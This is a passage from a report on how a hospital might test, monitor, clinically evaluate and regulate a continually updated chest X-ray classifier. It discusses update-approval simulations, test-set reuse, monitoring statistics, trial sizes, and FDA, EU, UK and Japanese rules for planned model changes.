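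| Comparison required for approval | Final sensitivity, updates slowly getting worse | Final sensitivity, updates alternately better and worse | Average sensitivity, model learning from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| None (every update approved) | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Latest approved version only | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Original version only | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
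| All approved versions, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first situation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching roles each time. Comparing updates only with the latest version let both measures fall by about seven points. Comparing only with the original prevented this but failed in the second situation, where the model had improved a great deal before some updates made it worse. A version could lose much of that progress and still beat the original. The hospital therefore needs to compare each update with both the latest version and the original.

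The last policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a window of 15 time steps. Each test uses part of this allowance, and the policy recovers that part once the test has left the window. A variant that allows more errors after an update has proved clearly superior gave almost the same results.

Strict testing can slow improvement when the first model is poor. In the third situation, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92%, compared with 83% under the error limit, although both ended at about 95%. The hospital's network also starts out poor, so this situation applies to its first months.

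The error limits also depend on a stable population. When the better of two versions kept changing, the limited policy had an average sensitivity of 69%, compared with 71% for a locked model. The simulations also used more new data at each step than the hospital gets in a batch. The one with slowly worsening updates started with 200 new cases per step and added ten more at each step. The hospital needs ten batches to collect 200 patients, with about ten masses among them.

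### Reusing a test set and monitoring a released version

The hospital can't collect 139 new masses for every update, so it will want to reuse the same test patients. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who tried 50 changes on one test set of 100 cases and deliberately built on whichever ones passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every change was harmful. With an ordinary test each time, the developer got at least one change approved in 75% of simulations. On the test set, the AUROC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

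Feng, Pennello and colleagues tell the developer only whether an update passed, not its score, which leaves much less information to exploit. Even so, the developer could submit any of 32,767 possible updates, depending on the sequence of 15 yes-or-no answers. A simple correction divides the error budget among all of them, so each gets a tiny share and good updates rarely pass. The researchers instead transfer an approved update's share to later tests. They also have the developer describe in advance how the model will be updated, and use the similarity between the planned and actual versions.

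With 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, the simple correction approved two updates on average and reached a final AUROC of 0.75, while the best new method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. In a second experiment, on predicting low blood pressure in intensive care, updates also had to keep the average predicted risk within five points of the observed frequency, a margin far too wide for masses.

Someone other than the engineer should hold the test set. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA guidance on planned updates calls for sequestered test data, meaning data kept away from the model's developers.

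After release, the hospital will want to check a version continually, and looking at an ordinary test every evening produces far too many false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains an alternative, the e-process, which stays valid whenever the observer decides to stop. It works like a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair or unfavourable as long as nothing is wrong. For masses, a simple version would be:

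1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Whenever only the old version detects a mass, multiply the score by 1.5.
3. Whenever only the new version detects one, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the new version is at least as sensitive as the old one, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the engineer checks it. Eight disagreements in a row against the new version would trigger the alarm. If the two versions disagree on 16% of masses, eight disagreements take about 50 batches to appear. Balachandran's monitoring method, which tracks overall accuracy, needed a median of 964 cases, or 48 of the hospital's batches, to detect deliberately harmful updates. A hospital that changed its model every evening would have replaced the harmful version and dozens of later ones before the alarm.

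### An acceptance procedure

Testing therefore has to follow a slower schedule than training. The engineer can keep a training copy that learns from every batch, and occasionally freeze a version of it as a candidate for release. The candidate never trains on later patients, so the engineer can test it on them while the training copy keeps learning from the same patients. This removes most of the conflict between testing and training, even if the hospital deletes its images every evening. But testing delays release, so a candidate tested on 139 batches lacks everything the training copy learned from those batches.

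A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Before the test, write down the margins, the number of patients and what will happen if the result is unclear.
2. Run the candidate silently on new patients, alongside the version in use and the original. Doctors see only the version in use, and the radiologist labels each X-ray before seeing any prediction.
3. Compare the candidate with both other versions on the same patients, separately for normal X-rays, effusions and masses.
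4. Compare its average predicted risk for each diagnosis with the observed share, and check high-risk patients separately if there are enough of them.
5. Measure its compatibility with the version in use, and have a radiologist look at the X-rays of patients whose result would change.
6. Accept the candidate, defer the decision or keep the old version. After release, go on running the old version silently so that the hospital can roll back.

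Another reason to include the original model in the comparison is that the hospital can easily keep it. Gonzalez, Sakas and Mukhopadhyay (2020) argue in *What is Wrong with Continual Learning in Medical Image Segmentation?* that a continually trained model should have to beat the simple alternative of keeping the earlier models, since storage space is rarely a problem in hospitals. The type of network Naim and colleagues used on chest X-rays takes up roughly 30 megabytes, so the hospital can keep every version it releases.

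The best use of a small sample is to review the cases where the update changed the model's output. Fifty X-rays are too few for precise statistics, but a radiologist may notice that most of the newly flagged patients were X-rayed on the portable machine.

Deferring should be the normal result when the data are compatible with both benefit and harm. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) includes "defer" among the decisions open to an AI system whose procedure keeps changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) also lets the model withhold a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the patient population changes only gradually, this method keeps the average loss from exceeding that penalty by more than a chosen margin. Withholding predictions has little downside at the hospital, because a radiologist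 reads every X-ray.

Rolling back an update should require less evidence than accepting one. If a new version is wrong in the first three disagreements about masses, the evidence against it is weak, because a version as good as the old one would have a 12.5% chance of the same result. But returning to a version with a longer record does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. After a rollback, the engineer should also restart the training copy from an earlier point, or the next candidate may have the same fault.

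Some questions remain out of reach for years, even with every patient available for testing:

| Question | Cases needed | Batches of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity for masses, about 88%, to within 3 points | 451 without a mass | 24 |
| Sensitivity for effusions, about 80%, to within 5 points | 246 effusions | 50 |
| Sensitivity for masses, about 90%, to within 5 points | 139 masses | 139 |
| Whether an update costs at most 5 points of sensitivity for masses | 396 masses | 396 |
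| Whether it costs at most 2 points | About 2,470 masses | About 2,470 |

If the versions disagree on 16% of masses, as the last two rows assume, ruling out a loss of two points would take about ten years. The hospital also can't determine whether one evening's training helped, or whether an update harms a small group of patients with masses. After 50 batches, it can tell that an average predicted risk of 10% for masses is too high, but it can't tell whether 6% is too high. For a diagnosis that affects one patient in 200, collecting even the 139 cases needed for a basic estimate of sensitivity would take more than five years.

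In the first months, the hospital can avoid most of these decisions by keeping the model out of patient care. The training copy can then accept every update without its mistakes affecting anyone. Accepting every update also worked best in the simulations of a model that was still learning. Once the copy's results level off, the hospital can freeze a candidate and use the next 139 batches to measure how many masses it detects.

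## Clinical evidence and regulatory approval

Suppose the hospital has frozen a candidate model that detects 40 of the 50 masses among 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 110 people who have none. Radiologists reading the same X-rays without the model find 42 masses, including 38 of the 40 that the model detects. The model can therefore help them find at most two more masses, and it also raises 110 false alarms. Those two patients benefit only if the radiologist believes the model, a CT scan follows, and earlier treatment works better than later treatment, none of which the model's accuracy measures.

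An accurate model can also fail because of conditions in the clinic. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review by Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, apparently the Google one mentioned earlier, that failed in Thailand because of poor lighting and slow internet connections. It rejected images or timed out, which disrupted the nurses' work. The rooms where nurses took the pictures may therefore have mattered more than a mismatch between the training data and the clinic's patients.

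Few models are tested enough to reveal such problems. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) cites reviews that found 41 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine worldwide by 2022 and 86 by 2024. It also cites a study of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices, more than 40% of which had no clinical validation data.

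### From replayed patients to a clinical trial

Researchers can collect clinical evidence in stages, starting with those that carry the least risk for patients:

| Stage | What the hospital does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective simulation | Replays stored patients through the whole update process | Whether the process works with live data |
| Silent use | Runs the system on new patients without showing doctors the output | How doctors respond to it |
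| Comparative trial | Compares care with and without the system | Whether the benefit lasts |
| Monitoring | Follows the system after release | What would have happened without it |

In the simulation, an engineer feeds in old X-rays in their original order and hides each label until the day the hospital received it. The computer then runs the full routine, including nightly training, acceptance tests and rollbacks. Naim and colleagues ran a simple version of this simulation, with one shuffled sequence of images and no acceptance test.

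Running the replay many times with resampled patients shows how often the update routine releases a harmful version of the model. If 300 independent replays produce no harmful release, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is roughly 3/300, or 1%. That limit applies only to patients like those in the archive. A hospital with no archive would have to use a public collection and sample normal X-rays, effusions and masses in the proportions seen in its own patients.

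Silent use tests the same routine on live data without showing clinicians the model's output, so the labels stay independent of the model. It can expose ordinary failures, such as a scanner that saves images in a new format or biopsy results that never reach the training program. It would probably also have exposed the problem of rejected images in Thailand.

A comparative trial is the first stage that can show a benefit to patients. Suppose radiologists detect 80% of masses on their own and the hospital hopes for 90% with the model. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

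n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1] / (0.9 − 0.8)²

which is 197 masses. Both groups together need 394, or nearly 8,000 patients. At 250 working days a year, the trial takes about 19 months. Showing that patients live longer would take far more, since only some of the additional masses are cancers and only some of those patients do better with earlier treatment.

The hospital also has to decide whether to randomise patients or radiologists. If it randomises patients, the same radiologist reads some X-rays with the model and others without it, and habits learned from the model may carry over to the comparison group. Randomising radiologists avoids this, but patients with the same radiologist have correlated results, so the trial needs more patients.

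### Testing the update procedure

A model updated every evening would go through 394 versions during that trial, and even one updated monthly would go through about 19. By the time the results appeared, the hospital would have stopped using most of the versions tested.

The trial can still answer a useful question if the hospital treats the update procedure as the intervention, because the procedure can stay fixed while the model's parameters change. The trial protocol would specify which patients supply training data, how many training steps the engineer takes, how many masses a test requires, which margins apply, and who can order a rollback. The trial would compare care under this procedure with ordinary care. If the engineer switched halfway through from training a small head to training the whole network, the hospital would be testing a new intervention.

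Such a trial estimates an average over all versions, which can hide a bad period. Suppose the system raises the detection rate by six percentage points for ten months, then a faulty update leaves it ten points below the rate without the system for two months. With equal numbers of patients each month, the average is still a gain of 3.3 points. The hospital should therefore record which version each patient received and have an independent committee review the results during the trial, using stopping rules that account for repeated reviews.

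A trial of the whole procedure also doesn't show that updating was worthwhile, because a locked model might have done just as well. A third group whose radiologists use a locked version could test this, but if detection were 88% with the locked model and 90% with the adaptive one, those two groups would need about 3,840 masses each, which would take the hospital about 30 years to collect. Running the locked version silently on the same patients, as in the paired tests of the previous section, is much more efficient. That comparison can show whether updating improves predictions, but not whether the improvement changes care.

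### The proposal for dynamic deployment

Rosenthal and colleagues call the usual approach linear because researchers train a model, freeze it, release it and then monitor it. They propose "dynamic deployment", in which training, use and monitoring happen together and the initial training counts only as pretraining. They define the intervention as the whole system, including its users, its interface and the mechanism that updates it. Feedback can come from patient outcomes, expert reviews or the time doctors spend on a task. A hospital might respond by updating the model's parameters, changing the interface or retraining the staff.

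Rosenthal and colleagues point to a precedent in early drug trials. Under the continual reassessment method, researchers use a Bayesian model to choose doses for new patients and update the model as results come in. These trials have existed for more than 30 years, so Rosenthal and colleagues think adaptive AI could use similar designs without entirely new regulatory mechanisms. They would allow deployments with a control group, to estimate the system's effect, as well as deployments without one.

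The dose trials support the idea of fixing the rules of adaptation in advance, but they provide little evidence about how a network will behave under those rules. In a dose trial, the drug stays the same and the statistical model typically has one or two parameters, so statisticians can simulate the model's behaviour thoroughly beforehand. The hospital's intervention is the network itself, which changes as it adapts and has millions of parameters.

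Deployment without a control group raises a more serious problem, because the hospital may not be able to tell why its results changed. If it finds fewer masses one spring, the cause could be a bad update, a new radiologist or a change in referrals, and it has to know which before it can decide whether to roll back the update. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that a hospital can judge the system by patient outcomes without separating the contributions of its parts, but outcomes alone would not identify the cause. Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate, as in the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues.

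The proposal is mainly about large language models, and Rosenthal and colleagues consider image-based diagnosis less likely to benefit than unstructured tasks such as writing notes. They also warn that continual learning may do more harm than good in high-risk uses or where no human checks the output. Collecting patient outcomes is costly, and feedback infrastructure requires investment. For a hospital whose diagnoses stay the same, these limits are reasons to prefer a locked model once learning has levelled off. They matter less in the first months, before doctors see the model's predictions.

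Fosset and colleagues agree that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to changing algorithms, because the trials are slow and their design is static. They distinguish between producing causal evidence of a system's effect on patients and monitoring the system in use and deciding when it needs a new formal evaluation. For the causal evidence, they discuss adaptive and pragmatic trials. Separating the two activities makes sense for the X-ray hospital, which has enough daily results to detect a broken scanner connection but far too few to prove a benefit.

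### What reporting guidelines ask about updates

The main guidelines for AI trials are SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for results, both from 2020. Under both, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the guidelines' developers left out continuously learning systems because the technology was too early in its development.

Two other guidelines address updates more directly. Under DECIDE-AI (2022), researchers running early studies in live care should report changes to the system during the study, with their timing and reasons. Under TRIPOD+AI (2024), researchers studying prediction models should describe any updating and report how the updated model performed. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of guidance and evidence from 2017 to 2025, recommends the MI-CLAIM checklist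 for documenting model updates, data sources and validation measures during a trial. The review accepts retraining partway through a trial, for example to remove a bias, but warns that unvalidated updates could endanger patients.

These guidelines work well for a study with two or three updates. For a procedure that produces dozens of candidate versions, readers would also need to know how many failed testing, how many accepted versions the hospital later withdrew, and how many patients received each version.

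### Change control plans in the United States

The FDA normally requires a new submission before a maker can release a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It keeps the three-part structure of the earlier final version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). For the X-ray classifier, the parts might look like this:

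| Part of the plan | What it contains | Possible content for the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes and the performance expected of them | Retrain the classification head on new X-rays with the same three diagnoses |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates | Test each candidate on at least 139 masses; release it only if it meets fixed margins |
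| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Better detection of masses; risk of missing small ones; radiologists read every X-ray |

A plan covers only what the maker has specified. If the hospital's plan described retraining with three diagnoses, adding collapsed lung as a fourth would fall outside it. So would testing a candidate on 40 masses instead of 139 because collecting them was taking too long. Under the 2024 text, a significant change that departs from the plan likely needs a new submission, and releasing it without one can make the device illegal to sell. A maker can decide not to release a planned update without breaking the plan. Minor changes that don't need a submission don't belong in the plan.

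The 2024 guidance explicitly covers updates that software installs automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". A device that retrains itself every evening is therefore not excluded in principle. But each update has to pass the tests in the protocol, and one batch is far too small for that. The guidance also recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. A hospital that trains its model only on its own patients' data would need partners or, since the guidance is not binding, could try to persuade the FDA that a model for one hospital needs testing only there.

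The FDA also recommends labelling that informs users of the plan, describes the updates already made and summarises the device's current performance. This would only partly prevent the misplaced trust that Bansal and colleagues found after updates, because a doctor who reads that overall accuracy rose by two points still doesn't know which kinds of mass the new version misses.

Pearl (2026) reports in *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients* that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices. That total includes devices without a change control plan, so far fewer are allowed to update under one. The total is an even poorer guide to how many learn on site. Rosenthal and colleagues describe frozen parameters as the norm and report few examples even of periodic updates. No widely known authorised device retrains a diagnostic network on each hospital's own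 patients.

### A contouring product described as self-updating

In August 2026, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported that GE HealthCare could now automatically update MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, software that outlines organs on scans so that doctors can plan radiotherapy. When GE HealthCare (2026) announced the clearance in June, it described the change control plan only as a framework for introducing future updates.

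The FDA (2026) clearance document, dated 27 March, shows that the software does not update itself. The maker, GE's subsidiary MIM Software, retrains the models, tests each new version and sends customers release notes. Customers then decide whether to install the update. Planned updates need no new submission, as Yesil Science says, but a hospital's installed model stays locked until the hospital replaces it.

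The document is a useful example of what a plan contains. It allows new models for additional scans, retraining on better data, retraining on network designs that the FDA has already cleared, and the use of existing models with certain new scanners. A retrained model may include an organ only if its outlines pass at least two of three tests:

- Distance: the average gap between the model's outline and the correct one is below 3 mm, and the result is statistically non-inferior to that of the latest released version.
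- Overlap: the outlines overlap by more than a minimum for that organ, and the result is again non-inferior to that of the latest version.
- User rating: clinicians give the outlines an average of at least 3 out of 5, where 3 means that correcting them takes less time than starting again.

The maker must also check results by age, sex, scanner and other subgroups, and estimate how much editing the model's outlines need overall.

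Comparing each update only with the latest version lets small losses accumulate, as in the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon. In the tests for the March clearance, the maker allowed a margin of 2 mm on the distance measure. The left eye's outline had an average error of about 0.6 mm. If the same margin applied to updates, two updates could raise that error to nearly 3 mm without failing the distance test. The fixed 3 mm limit would prevent a further increase, and the overlap and user tests might stop the decline earlier. Also comparing each update with the original version would be a simple safeguard.

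Under federal law, a maker can seek clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a change control plan, but must use the version from before any changes under the plan. This prevents gradual losses under one plan from lowering the standard for the next product. The rule doesn't apply to the updates themselves.

Even a large company had too few test cases. Its test set had 189 images from seven institutions, but all the images for the brain model came from one of them. Nine of that model's 17 structures had too few cases to show equivalence on overlap, so they qualified on distance and user ratings instead. The model's outlines of the two cochleas, which are tiny parts of the inner ear, had overlaps of 0.20 and 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although users rated them 4.75 out of 5.

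This may be acceptable for software whose outlines a trained professional reviews and corrects. The FDA document also states that the product is not for detecting or outlining lesions. A missed mass is harder to notice than a badly outlined eye, so the same two-out-of-three rule would be a poor standard for the X-ray classifier.

### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The agency asked for comments on topics including how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports responses from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs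 Professionals Society (RAPS). The American Medical Association wants oversight that depends on a device's risk.

In December 2026, the hospital can make planned updates through the existing system of change control plans, because a discussion paper doesn't change the law and the X-ray classifier is not generative. The consultation could still influence later rules on monitoring.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan

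Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take measures against such feedback loops. One such measure would be to have radiologists label X-rays before they see the model's output.

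Article 43 requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the European check before sale, after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. This resembles an American change control plan, but the Act gives much less detail on what the plan must contain.

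Neither article binds makers of medical devices yet. Under the 2024 Act, the requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028. In December, it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act in which the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. The Medical Device Regulation, a separate law, already applies and requires an independent body to assess most diagnostic software.

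The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for change control plans in 2023. The principles, which are not law, call for plans that are focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for a device's whole life. In October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

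Japan has had a comparable legal route, called IDATEN, since 2020. A manufacturer can have a plan for future changes confirmed in advance and then make them by notifying the authorities, without a full new approval for each one. As in the United States, this speeds up planned updates, but the manufacturer must still show that they work.

### Models built and used inside one hospital

All these systems mainly concern companies that sell devices. A hospital that trains a model on 20 of its own X-rays a day is more likely to be building it for its own use, and the rules for that are less clear.

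In the United States, the classifier would probably count as a device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA's requirements for the hospital are less certain. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice don't have to register as manufacturers, but it is debatable whether this exemption covers a hospital's engineering department. Supplying the model to other hospitals would make the exemption much harder to claim.

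In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use the same way it regulates other devices. A federal court struck the rule down in March 2025. The decision did not concern AI software, but it may make the FDA more cautious about regulating what healthcare providers make for themselves.

The European Union explicitly exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The institution still has to meet the general safety and performance requirements, keep documentation and review its experience with the device. It may not produce the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another organisation. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. This condition could be the hardest for the X-ray hospital to meet, because companies already sell software that finds masses and effusions on chest X-rays.

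In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed a separate American framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks Congress should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts interviewed for the article supported the plan, but that is too few to establish a consensus.

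There is a reasonable case for a middle course between a commercial submission and no outside review. The cost of a commercial submission is hard to justify for a model that only one hospital will use, and a hospital can monitor its own patients and radiologists more closely than a company can. But without outside review, the same people might build the model, choose the tests and decide whether it passes.

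The main argument against lighter rules is that a missed mass harms a patient equally whether a company or the hospital wrote the software. Hospital-built models may also have weaker evidence, because a company can pool test cases from dozens of sites, whereas this hospital needs 139 batches for one reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity. Lighter rules could also encourage companies to develop products through partner hospitals to avoid commercial review.

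Limiting the framework to academic centres would reduce some of these risks, since they tend to have more patients and statisticians. But it would exclude many smaller hospitals, probably including the one with no archive. A useful minimum for them would be an outside body that holds the test cases and approves each release. Several small hospitals could share one and pool their cases. Ten hospitals of this size would collect 139 masses in about 14 working days, although a model could still fail at one hospital without the pooled result showing it.
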